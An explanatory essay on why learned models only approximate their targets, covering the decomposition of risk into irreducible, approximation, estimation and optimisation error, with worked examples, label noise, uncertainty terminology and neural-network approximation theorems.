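# Why learned models only approximate their targets, and which of their errors training can remove

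## What a learned model approximates, and the parts of its error

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs that a computer has chosen by fitting examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. A spam filter maps an email to "spam" or "not spam"; a language model maps text to probabilities for the next word. The chosen function almost always differs somewhere from the relation its builders wanted. Part of the difference comes from the model and its training, and a larger model, more data or a better search during training could in principle remove it. Another part would remain for any predictor using the same inputs. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from samples, has a standard way to separate these parts and divide the removable one by cause.

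### The basic terms

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the vocabulary through a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never tasted a papaya and wants to know which ones at the market will be good. The input is a papaya's colour and softness, which the newcomer can see and feel. The output is whether the papaya is tasty, and the target is the relation between the input and the output. The data distribution describes how often each combination of colour, softness and taste occurs at the market. The newcomer knows neither the target nor the distribution, and can learn about them only by tasting papayas, which make up the training set.

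A loss is a number that scores one prediction against one outcome. For verdicts it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and for quantities it is often the squared difference between prediction and outcome. In another of the textbook's examples, a model predicts a baby's birth weight from three ultrasound measurements. Under squared loss, a miss of 200 grams has four times the loss of a miss of 100 grams. The risk of a predictor f is its average loss over the data distribution, R(f) = E(loss(f(x), y)), where x is the input, y the outcome and E the average over the distribution. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk of a papaya rule is the share of the market's papayas that it misjudges.

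A learner cannot compute the risk, because the distribution is unknown. It can compute the average loss on the training set, but the two may differ greatly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine papayas spread evenly over a square chart of colour against softness, with the tasty ones filling a smaller square that covers half the area. A rule that repeats the known label for every papaya in the training set and answers "not tasty" for all others has zero training loss but a risk of one half, because it misclassifies practically every tasty papaya outside the training set.

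One defence against such rules is to decide in advance which functions are eligible. The function class is the set of functions that a given kind of model can represent. For papayas, it might contain every rule that classifies a papaya as tasty if it falls inside a particular rectangle on the chart. For a neural network of a given design, it contains every function the network can compute with some setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

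The best possible predictor, or Bayes predictor, has the lowest risk of all functions of the available inputs, including those outside the class. Suppose that 80 in every 100 papayas of a certain colour and softness taste good. The best prediction for that combination is "tasty", which is wrong 20 times in 100. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the average outcome among cases with the same input. Both predictions depend on the data distribution, which the learner doesn't have, so it can only try to get close. Many people call the Bayes predictor the "target function", as Shwartz-Ziv (2023) mentions in course slides for New York University, but it is safer to distinguish it from the target, which is how papayas actually taste. Two papayas that look and feel the same may taste different, so the Bayes predictor matches the target only as closely as colour and softness allow.

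### Four parts of the risk

Four functions are enough to take the risk apart. Let b be the best possible predictor, g the function in the class with the lowest risk, h the function in the class with the lowest loss on the training set, and m the model that training actually returned. Then

R(m) = R(b) + (R(g) − R(b)) + (R(h) − R(g)) + (R(m) − R(h))

The terms on the right cancel to leave R(m), so the equation holds for any loss and any distribution. R(b) is the irreducible error. The three differences after it are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Their sum is the reducible error, or excess risk.

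The division goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, the founders of statistical learning theory. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) recounts how work following their first paper of 1968 separated three matters: what the model can approximate, how well the rule for choosing a function from a sample performs, and what the algorithm can compute. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) traces the split between approximation and estimation error to the pair's 1974 book. Optimisation error became a separate term in 2007, when *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet) pointed out that finding h exactly often takes too much computation and that practitioners settle for something near it.

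Changing the model, the training set or the search cannot lower the irreducible error, because R(b) depends on none of them. It changes only when the problem changes. For example, a newcomer who also smells the papayas has a new input, and therefore a new best possible predictor. *Error decomposition*, a set of EPFL course notes, therefore warns that a reported test error below the irreducible error points to luck on a small test set or to a data leak.

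Approximation error shrinks when a larger or better-chosen class contains a function closer to b. The size of the training set doesn't affect it. Estimation error arises because the loss on a sample only estimates the risk, so the function that best fits the sample is usually not the best in the class. More examples shrink this error, and a smaller class usually does too, because it has fewer functions that could fit the sample better than g by chance. Optimisation error generally shrinks with a longer or better search for h.

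These remedies work against each other. According to Bottou and Bousquet, a larger class lowers approximation error but raises estimation error and lengthens the computation, while a more exact search takes more time. The best compromise depends on whether examples or computing time runs out first. If examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, one can reduce optimisation error to almost nothing and then only has to balance the size of the class against the size of the sample. If computing time runs out first, a rougher search may well give the lower risk, because the time it saves can be used to process more examples.

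Approximation error and estimation error are never negative, because b has the lowest risk of all functions and g has the lowest in the class. Optimisation error can be negative because h is the best fit to the training data, not to the distribution, so a search that stops short of h may find a function with lower risk.

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) separates two parts of estimation error. One comes from learning from a finite sample. The other arises when the learning algorithm would fail to pick g even with the whole distribution to learn from, so more data of the same kind would not remove it.

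Theorists often state the split as a bound instead of an equation. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure optimisation error as the gap in training loss between m and h. For the statistical part, they take twice the largest gap between training loss and risk for any model in the class. Their terms add up to an upper bound on the average excess risk, so a large term is weak evidence that the corresponding part of the actual error is large.

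People use "approximation error" loosely for any gap between a model and its target, and its technical definition varies too. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define it as the whole of R(g), including the irreducible error, and say in a footnote that others subtract R(b). The narrower definition, R(g) − R(b), is more useful here because it isolates the error that a better function class could remove. It also differs from "bias" in the bias–variance split, which concerns the average of many trained models.

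### A straight line fitted to a curve

For example, suppose the inputs x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each observed outcome is the target, x squared, plus random noise with mean zero and variance 0.01. Under squared-error loss, the best possible predictor is x squared, and its risk is 0.01, the variance of the noise.

If the function class consists of straight lines, the line with the lowest risk has a slope equal to the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through (1/2, 1/3), the average input and average outcome, so its equation is y = x − 1/6. It is too low by 1/6 at both ends of the interval and too high by 1/12 in the middle. The approximation error is the average squared gap between the line and the curve. It equals the variance of x², 4/45, minus the 1/12 that the line accounts for, which is 1/180, or about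 0.0056.

Now suppose there are 100 training points. Least squares, the method that picks the line with the smallest sum of squared misses on the training set, will return a line close to x − 1/6 but not equal to it. *PAC-Bayesian bounds for the Gram matrix and least squares regression* (2016) proves that, for least squares with random inputs, the excess error over the best line falls at the exact rate C/n, where n is the number of examples and C is a constant. The proof does not assume that the truth is linear. Here C is the average of the best line's squared miss, weighted by 1 + 12(x − 1/2)² because points near the ends of the interval have more leverage on the fit. The noise contributes 0.02 to C, which is its variance times two, the number of coefficients in a line. The curve contributes another 1/70, about 0.014. Dividing the sum by 100 gives an estimation error of about 0.0003, ignoring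 terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

The curve contributes to the estimation error because the inputs are random, an effect that *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) works out in general. Even without noise, a training set with many points near 1 tilts the fitted line one way, and a set with many points near 0 tilts it the other way. If the experimenter had fixed the inputs in advance and measured the error at those same inputs, the misfit would add nothing to the estimation error.

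Least squares for a line has an exact formula, so there is no optimisation error, and the total risk is about 0.0159. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove that for linear predictors under squared loss, the expected risk always equals the sum of the noise, the approximation error and the estimation terms, whatever method produced the fit.

The quadratic functions a + bx + cx² include the target, so their approximation error is zero. Their estimation error is also easier to find. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that when a class contains the target, the excess risk is close to the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by n, which here is 0.01 × 3/100, or 0.0003.

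| Function class | Training points | Irreducible | Approximation | Estimation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0056 | 0.0003 | 0.0159 |
| Line | 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0056 | under 0.00001 | 0.0156 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0103 |
| Quadratic | 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0 | under 0.00001 | 0.0100 |

A hundred times more data takes the line from 0.0159 to 0.0156, and no amount of data will take it lower. Somebody who saw the 0.0159 and responded by collecting examples would be working on about 2% of the error. Changing the class removes the 0.0056 at once. Neither step touches the 0.01. (On the textbook's wider definition, the line's approximation error would be the full 0.0156, which hides the fact that a quadratic can remove only about a third of it.)

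Optimisation error would appear if an iterative search replaced the formula and stopped too soon. Suppose the data are so plentiful that the least-squares line and the best line coincide, and the search stops at a slope of 0.9 instead of 1, with the line still passing through the averages. The risk rises by 0.1 squared times the variance of the inputs, or about 0.0008, which is more than twice the increase from fitting the line to only 100 points.

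The richer class does not always have the lower error, either. If the noise variance rises from 0.01 to 1 and the sample stays at 100 points, the quadratic has an estimation error of about 0.03. The line has an estimation error of about 0.020 and the same approximation error as before, 0.0056, for a total of roughly 0.026. On these first-order figures, the line is the better choice until the sample reaches about 180 points, even though it has the wrong shape.

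The quadratic does well at low noise because whoever chose it knew that the target was a quadratic. Nobody knows the form of the target for spam filtering or next-word prediction, and no learning algorithm can make up for that on every problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the "no free lunch" theorem for yes-or-no predictions. For any learning algorithm and any training set size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution for which a perfect predictor exists, but on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a model with a risk of 1/8 or more. All of that error is reducible, since the irreducible error is zero. But the theorem concerns the worst distribution, and the problems people train models on may be much easier. When can approximation, estimation and optimisation error reach zero in practice, with an unknown target,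 a finite sample and limited computing time?

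## Irreducible error: what the best possible predictor still gets wrong

Irreducible error is the error that remains when approximation, estimation and optimisation error are all zero. It depends on how much outcomes vary among cases that have the same inputs.

### Why no function of the same inputs does better

Under squared loss, take all the cases with a particular input x, and let μ(x) be their average outcome. A predictor that answers f(x) has an expected loss on these cases of

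E((Y − f(x))² | X = x) = Var(Y | X = x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

where X and Y are the input and the outcome as random quantities. To derive this, split the miss, Y − f(x), into Y − μ(x) and μ(x) − f(x), and square the sum. The cross term vanishes because Y − μ(x) averages to zero. The choice of f affects only the last term, which falls to zero when f(x) = μ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

R(b) = E(Var(Y | X))

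or the expected conditional variance. For the noisy curve x² in the previous section, that was 0.01.

For classification with the 0-or-1 loss, a predictor that answers class k at input x is wrong with probability 1 − P(Y = k | X = x). The most probable class makes this smallest, so the Bayes error is

R(b) = E(1 − max P(Y = k | X))

with the maximum taken over the classes k. Guessing in proportion does worse. For the papayas of which 80 in 100 taste good, a rule that answers "tasty" at random for 80% of them, and "not tasty" for the rest, is wrong 32% of the time instead of 20%.

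Developers usually train language models with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) repeats a proof that a person who believes a probability distribution minimizes their expected log loss by stating that distribution, and that this expected loss equals the distribution's entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. If the stated probabilities match the real frequencies, the average loss that remains is H(Y | X), the conditional entropy of the outcome Y given the input X. A model that gives heads a probability of one half therefore has a loss of one bit on every toss of a fair coin, even though its probabilities are correct.

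### The floor belongs to the inputs

Suppose a machine sorts two equally common kinds of part by a single noisy reading. The readings are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is −1 for one kind and 1 for the other. No classifier that sees only this reading can have a lower error rate than the rule that puts the dividing line at zero. That rule errs when the noise pushes a reading more than one standard deviation towards the wrong side, which happens 15.9% of the time.

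Now add a second reading of the same quality, with noise independent of the first. The average of the two has the same mean as before but half the variance, so the noise has to exceed √2 standard deviations to cause an error. The Bayes error falls to 7.9%, and with four readings it is 2.3%. The parts are the same parts throughout. (A copy of the first reading would achieve nothing, because it has the same noise in it.)

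An extra input cannot raise the irreducible error, because a predictor can ignore it, but even an informative input may not lower the Bayes error. Suppose the machine stores only whether each reading was positive or negative. With one reading this loses nothing, because the best rule used only the sign. With two signs, the predictor is right 96.6% of the time when they agree and has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. The overall error is still 15.9%, because the second sign never improves the predictor's choice. If the machine instead outputs probabilities scored by squared loss, the second sign lowers the irreducible error from 0.133 to 0.091.

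Irreducible error can be high even when nothing in the world is random. For example, two switches might control a lamp that is on only when exactly one of them is up. Someone who sees only one switch, and for whom the other is equally likely to be up or down, will predict the lamp wrongly half the time.

### Chance and missing inputs

A learner often cannot tell chance from missing inputs. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* describes simulations in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher" network. Inputs the student could not observe acted like noise in the teacher's outputs, and so did the parts of a fixed rule that the student's design could not implement. Training went much the same way in both cases, but only the unobserved inputs contribute to irreducible error, because a larger function class would remove the error from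 the parts the student could not implement.

School grades are a well-documented case of missing inputs. The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of American families who had a child around the year 2000. In a prediction contest based on the study, 160 teams received 12,942 features describing each child's life from birth to age nine, along with the age-15 grade averages of 2,121 children, and had to predict the grades of others. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the size of an error depended far more on the family than on the technique. The best model for grades had a squared error only 19% lower than predicting the training average for everyone.

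Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The primary interviewer knew neither the grades nor the prediction. Some of the causes they found arose after age nine, the last age covered by the model's features. A boy the study calls Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. Other causes were present in early childhood, but nobody had asked about them. Lola's average was 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. When she was young, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble.

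Coarse measurement also hid relevant facts, much as storing only the sign of a reading hides its size. In the survey, Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and being put out of the house. The model could not distinguish her from other children who had given the same answer and whose other data matched hers. It predicted an average of 2.71, but her actual average was 1.25.

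These stories show how irreducible error can arise in such a task, but not how much of it there is. The best model's error also includes reducible error, and the study does not measure the two separately. A cause is also easy to find once the outcome is known, and other children may well have kept their grades up through similar events. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

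Asking thousands more questions may improve predictions or make them worse. More features lower the irreducible error but can raise the estimation error, because each combination of values becomes rarer in the training set. Even if each of the 12,942 features had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived. Adding more children would lower the estimation error but not the irreducible error.

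Yan and Rahal (2024) reply in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that such error should not be called irreducible without qualification. They divide the gap between prediction and outcome into model error, errors in measuring the outcome, missing or badly measured features, and a remainder due to inherent randomness. They argue that only the remainder is permanent, and that nobody can measure it because nobody knows what data it will become possible to collect. They worry that calling lives unpredictable might discourage policies that would use better predictions to prevent harm.

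There is less disagreement here than the title suggests. Lundberg and colleagues say that irreducible error falls if the task changes, and new features change the task. How much of the error better measurement could remove is still an open question. Better measurement might have recorded Lola's neighbour or the state of Hennessey's home. I find it much harder to see what anyone could have measured in a nine-year-old to predict one term in the basement six years later, and a prediction made at 14 would be a different task.

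Later evidence from the Netherlands separates sample size from the other causes somewhat better. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, ran a contest to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years, using registers of the full Dutch population and a survey whose respondents could be linked to them. More than 150 entrants submitted over 70 models, and performance remained modest. The survey, which asked about subjective matters such as whether people intended to have children, gave slightly better predictions than the registers, and combining the two helped slightly.

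Small samples are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, as Sivak and Stulp conclude. They suggest that life outcomes may be inherently unpredictable. But even the best models fell short of the accuracy that randomness in conception and fetal survival would allow, so that randomness cannot explain the shortfall. Missing inputs, later events and reducible error remain possible causes.

### Random label errors

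Sometimes the outcome recorded in the data is simply wrong. Suppose the true classes are perfectly predictable, but a careless clerk flips 10% of the yes-or-no labels at random. A perfect classifier now disagrees with the label in exactly those cases and scores an error of 10%. More generally, if a classifier is truly wrong on a share e of cases and the clerk flips a share r of labels, its measured error is

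e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e

The left side adds wrong answers on examples with intact labels to right answers on examples with flipped labels. At r = 0.1, a classifier with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 14%. The part-sorting rule's measured error is 22.7% instead of 15.9%.

Random flips don't change which classifier is best, so long as they affect fewer than half the labels. If the true probability of "yes" for some input is above one half, the flips bring the probability of a recorded "yes" closer to one half but keep it above. Training can therefore still find the right rule given enough examples, and the 10% error then comes entirely from wrong labels. That error is irreducible when the flipped labels define the task, because no function of the inputs could predict the flips. Yan and Rahal would class it as reducible, which is right if someone can recheck the labels.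 All of this assumes that the flips are unrelated to the input. If a clerk mislabels the same kind of case every time, the model learns from a wrong target, which is a different sort of error.

### Questions with more than one right answer

A correct label can also be one of several that would have been correct. Ask ten people for a short poem about rain and they will write ten poems. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a ceiling that applies to such tasks as well as to arithmetic and code. In this account, a task consists of a prompt X, a target output Y, and a context C containing everything that bears on the output but is missing from the prompt. H(Y) is the entropy of the output before one sees the prompt, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy left afterwards. The difference between them is the mutual information I(X; Y), and the reliability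 ceiling is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

R* is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes. Suppose there are eight equally likely answers, so the uncertainty, H(Y), is three bits. The prompt rules out half of them, a file the model hasn't seen would rule out half of the rest, and the choice between the last two depends on the user's taste. The prompt supplies one of the three bits, so R* is one third.

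The proof rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing can lose information about something but cannot create it. A model turns the prompt X into an internal representation T, and T into an output. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which lets one expand the information that X and T jointly have about Y in two orders:

I(X; Y) + I(T; Y | X) = I(T; Y) + I(X; Y | T)

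The second term on the left is zero because T depends only on X and on random numbers unrelated to Y. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(T; Y) is at most I(X; Y). The same argument shows that the output contains no more information about Y than T does. Dividing by H(Y) gives the ceiling, which holds for a model of any size or design.

Majumdar then divides the context into a resolvable part, which somebody could supply, and a subjective part, which depends on the reader or the cultural moment and has no fixed value. Writing these as C₁ and C₂,

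1 − R* = I(C₁; Y | X) / H(Y) + I(C₂; Y | X, C₁) / H(Y)

In the example with eight answers, each term is one third. Giving the model the missing file raises the ceiling to two thirds, and no other file will raise it further. A second theorem shows that, in general, added context never lowers the ceiling. If the context is related to the output only through the resolvable part, it can raise the ceiling by at most the first term.

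The two terms account for the whole gap only if the prompt and the context together determine the output. Predicting a dice roll would require a third term for chance. The line between the two kinds of context is also partly a matter of judgement. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable and aesthetic judgements as subjective, but asking the user enough questions might make some aesthetic judgements resolvable too. If a question has one fixed answer, H(Y | X) is zero even if a particular model hasn't learned that answer, so the model's error is reducible and not part of the gap.

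More importantly, a model's accuracy can exceed R*. Suppose the right answer is "yes" in 99% of cases, regardless of the prompt. The prompt then removes no uncertainty, so R* is zero, but a model that always answers "yes" is right 99% of the time. R* can also be low when all of the model's answers are correct. If 1,024 programs meet a specification and the reference solution is equally likely to be any of them, ten bits of uncertainty remain after the prompt. A model will match the reference about once in a thousand attempts, even if every program it writes works.

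Majumdar acknowledges this for code and sets the ceiling at 1 when programs that do the same job count as the same output. It seems right to treat poems the same way. If a reader would be happy with any of a thousand poems, the model makes no error by writing one of them instead of the reference. A later result in the paper allows for a tolerance, but its lower bound on the failure rate weakens as each output becomes acceptable for more reference answers. For the eight answers above, the bound is one third if only an exact match counts, although the lowest achievable failure rate is three quarters. If each output is acceptable for two of the answers, the bound drops to zero, which holds for any predictor.

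The paper also compares public benchmarks. On most of the writing benchmarks, the leading models' scores cluster well below the maximum, while on the mathematics benchmarks where scores cluster, they do so near the maximum. This pattern would be expected if the best achievable score were lower for writing. But the scores might also cluster because developers use similar methods and data, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

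### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the literature discusses irreducible and reducible error as "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance, and "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces both. Researchers commonly call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible, but they disagree about whether this is true and what means of reduction should count.

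In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), a paper on engineering risk, Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on who is building the model. The part-sorting machine's 15.9% is aleatory for an operator who has one sensor and no prospect of another, but an operator with a second sensor available should call about half of it epistemic. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) compares the argument over these labels to the old one between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians, since what is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

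Other critics find that measures of epistemic uncertainty conflict. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case in which the evidence has eliminated all but two models, and each predicts a different answer with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many models remain plausible.

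Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty and the field's usual measure of it. In the proof's example, all the training inputs are 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that was set by a single coin flip. More examples at input 0 reveal nothing about this bit, so the predictor remains one bit short of knowing the label at input 1, though one observation there would reveal it. The usual measure, the mutual information between the hidden bit and the label at input 1, counts the whole bit as epistemic, but the usual definition, uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, excludes it.

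Young accepts that the term "reducible" still works if it was always meant to include data from other sources, but then one has to say which data. Methods that collect more samples for uncertain cases usually assume that the samples will come from the same source. The proposed remedy is to use three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more data from the same source removes, and uncertainty that only a different source removes. The construction is artificial, but less extreme versions behave similarly. If one example in a thousand comes from input 1, a sample of 100 still has a 90% chance of containing none. A bank that observes repayments only from the applicants it accepted has much the same problem with those it refused.

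If irreducible error is the error that the best possible predictor still makes, then the error at input 1 is reducible, because a predictor that knew the relation there would make no error. However, more of the same data won't reduce it.

Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the confusion to two words that are used in too many senses. "Aleatoric" may refer to the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or a current estimate of that uncertainty. These can all differ. They propose starting from a decision and its loss, and defining uncertainty as the loss someone expects from the best action given their current beliefs. This yields variance for squared loss and entropy for log loss. It also separates uncertainty from accuracy, since beliefs may be confident and wrong. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review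 for physicists, describes a related ambiguity. Machine-learning researchers usually use "the model" to mean the trained function, or its function class, because they have little insight into the process that generated the data.

Suppose we model the x² data as a straight line plus a constant amount of noise, and estimate both from unlimited data. The estimated noise variance will be 0.0156 instead of the true 0.01, because it includes the error from fitting a straight line to a curve.

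## Error from the limits of the model itself

The extra 0.0056 in that noise estimate is the line's approximation error. Neural networks are far more flexible than lines, but the "universal approximation theorems" are narrower than the claim people sometimes cite them for, that a network can learn any function.

### The universal approximation theorems

The theorems concern networks with a single hidden layer, which compute

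G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + θ_N)

Here x is a list of input numbers. Each of the N hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant θ, and applies a fixed activation function σ. The network's output is the sum of the units' outputs, weighted by α.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, assumes that σ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that σ(t) tends to 0 as t goes to −∞ and to 1 as t goes to +∞. Then, for every continuous function f on the unit cube and every ε > 0, there is a sum G of this form with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube.

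*Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) showed that σ need not be S-shaped. If σ is bounded and not constant, some network makes the average squared gap between G and f as small as one likes, for any distribution of inputs and any f whose average square is finite. (The printed theorem has "unbounded", but the abstract and the proof require a bounded σ.) If σ is also continuous, some network comes within any given tolerance of a continuous f at every point of a closed and bounded region.

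The widely used activation ReLU, max(0, x), is unbounded. Hornik's result still covers it, because two ReLU units can form the bounded function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. The result does not extend to polynomial activations. If σ is the square, the network can compute only polynomials of degree two or less, however many units it has.

Cybenko argues by contradiction. If the sums could not get close to every continuous function, some nonzero weighting of the cube, with positive and negative weights allowed, would make every possible hidden unit average to zero. Multiplying a unit's w and θ by a huge number turns the sigmoid into a sharp step, so the total weight on either side of every flat cut through the cube would have to be zero. Only the zero weighting has this property, which is a contradiction. The original proof of that last step contained an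 error, and Cybenko (1992) published a correction under the same title, crediting Raymond Melton with a valid proof.

This argument does not construct a network, and it neither specifies nor bounds the number of units or the weights. Cybenko wrote that the results concerned only existence, and suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

The theorems also take the tolerance as given and then guarantee that some large enough network meets it. Any network trained in practice has a fixed size, and the networks of that size form one function class with its own approximation error. Under squared loss, the theorems imply that this error tends to zero as the size grows, but not that it is zero at any size.

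### Straight pieces and a curve

No finite ReLU network equals x² everywhere between 0 and 1. Each ReLU unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so the graph of a finite network with one input consists of finitely many straight pieces, whereas the graph of x² is curved over every interval.

Getting close is easy, though. If we join k + 1 equally spaced points on the curve with straight lines, the line between neighbouring points at a and b lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is widest halfway between them, where it is a quarter of the squared spacing, so the largest error is 1/(4k²), or 0.0025 for k = 10.

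The approximation error under squared loss is much smaller. Lowering the whole chain of lines by its average gap, 1/(6k²), leaves an average squared error of 1/(180k⁴), the lowest possible with k pieces. For k = 1 this is 1/180, the error of the best straight line. For k = 10 it is about 0.0000006, too small to notice beside the 0.01 that the noise in the example contributes.

A network with one hidden layer needs roughly one unit for each piece. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, describes a cheaper construction that uses depth. Three ReLU units can compute a "tooth", a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0. Feeding the output of one tooth into another gives two teeth, a third round gives four, and so on. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the functions after each round, then

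x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m

is exactly the chain of 2^m lines that join points on x². Every round quarters the largest error. Ten rounds produce 1,024 pieces and an error of about 0.00000024 with a few dozen units, where a single hidden layer would need about a thousand.

### The cost of accuracy

Most targets have more than one input. Suppose a function of d inputs has bounded derivatives up to order s. Dividing each side of the unit cube into N parts gives N^d cells. Within a cell, a polynomial that matches the function's value and its derivatives below order s at one point has an error of about N^(−s). An error of e therefore requires N to be about e^(−1/s), which makes the number of cells about e^(−d/s). Each cell needs a few coefficients of its own, so the number of parameters is also roughly e^(−d/s).

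With ten inputs and two derivatives, the exponent is −5, so cutting the error tenfold requires 100,000 times as many parameters. Yarotsky proves that ReLU networks can achieve this rate, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/e.

*Optimal Nonlinear Approximation* (DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, 1989) proves that no method can do better if its parameters depend continuously on the target, so that a slight change in the target changes the parameters only slightly. The proof considers all combinations of n + 1 small bumps with a fixed overall size, where n is the number of parameters. A theorem of Borsuk's implies that any continuous rule for choosing n parameters must assign the same ones to some combination f and to its opposite, −f. The method then gives the same approximation for both, and must miss one of them by at least the size of f. Bumps narrow enough to fit n + 1 of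 them into the cube can have a height of about n^(−s/d) before their derivatives become too large, and this height is the lower limit on the error.

DeVore and colleagues point out that without the continuity condition, a single parameter is enough to reach any accuracy. One can make an infinite list that contains a function as close as desired to each target function, let the parameter value k select the kth function, and let values in between blend neighbouring functions. The parameter needs enough digits to identify the right function.

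The condition also rules out good choices for ordinary networks. *Continuity of Approximation by Neural Networks in Lp Spaces* (Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt, 2001) proves that, for a standard family of average errors, no continuous way of choosing a network stays within a fixed amount of the best available approximation. Training need not satisfy the condition, so the factor of 100,000 is not a strict minimum.

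Yarotsky's lower bounds drop the condition but require one network design for all the functions in the class. If depth grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of 1/e, the old rate still holds almost unchanged. If depth is unrestricted, the proof shows only that the network needs at least about e^(−d/(2s)) weights. Very deep networks can manage with somewhat fewer weights than the old rate implies. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) cites a later theorem of Yarotsky's for functions with limited slope, in which the error falls as the number of weights to the power −2/d instead of the usual −1/d.

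All of these rates describe the hardest functions in a class. A different class can have a much better rate, as Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found. Barron breaks the target into waves and adds up their amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency. The total, C, is large if the target oscillates strongly. On a ball of radius r, some network with n sigmoidal units has an average squared error of at most

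(2rC)²/n

in any number of dimensions. The proof treats the target as an average over an infinite population of hidden units. A random sample of n units estimates this average much as a poll of n voters estimates the opinion of an electorate, and the accuracy of a poll depends on the size of the sample. If somebody instead fixes n functions in advance and adjusts only their coefficients, the squared error for some targets in the class is at least of order n^(−2/d).

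| Functions of ten inputs | Method | Growth in parameters for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two derivatives | Continuous choice of parameters | 100,000 times |
| Two derivatives | One ReLU design, any depth | about 316 times (lower bound) |
| Limited slope | Continuous choice of parameters | 10 billion times |
| Limited slope | Very deep ReLU network | 100,000 times |
| Limited C | Functions fixed in advance | 10 billion times (lower bound) |
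| Limited C | One hidden layer | 100 times |

The first four rows refer to the largest error and the last two to the root of the average squared error.

The constant C in Barron's rate may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the size of the network then grows exponentially too. Two derivatives are not enough in general to keep C finite; for ten inputs, Barron's sufficient condition uses derivatives up to the seventh order. Barron also did not know of an algorithm that provably finds an accurate network in a time polynomial in the number of inputs. Siegel and Xu (2024), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n Widths*, later gave sharp lower bounds for related classes and for activations that include ReLU, so there is a limit to how much better proofs could improve the rates.

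### More functions than models

Counting is enough to show that a model cannot exactly represent most yes-or-no functions. Take a model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each. Its parameters hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so there are at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) different models of this design. An input of 50 bits, about six characters of text, has 2⁵⁰, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵, possible values. A yes-or-no function gives one of two answers for each value, so there are 2^(1.1 × 10¹⁵) such functions, and models of this design can equal only a tiny fraction of them.

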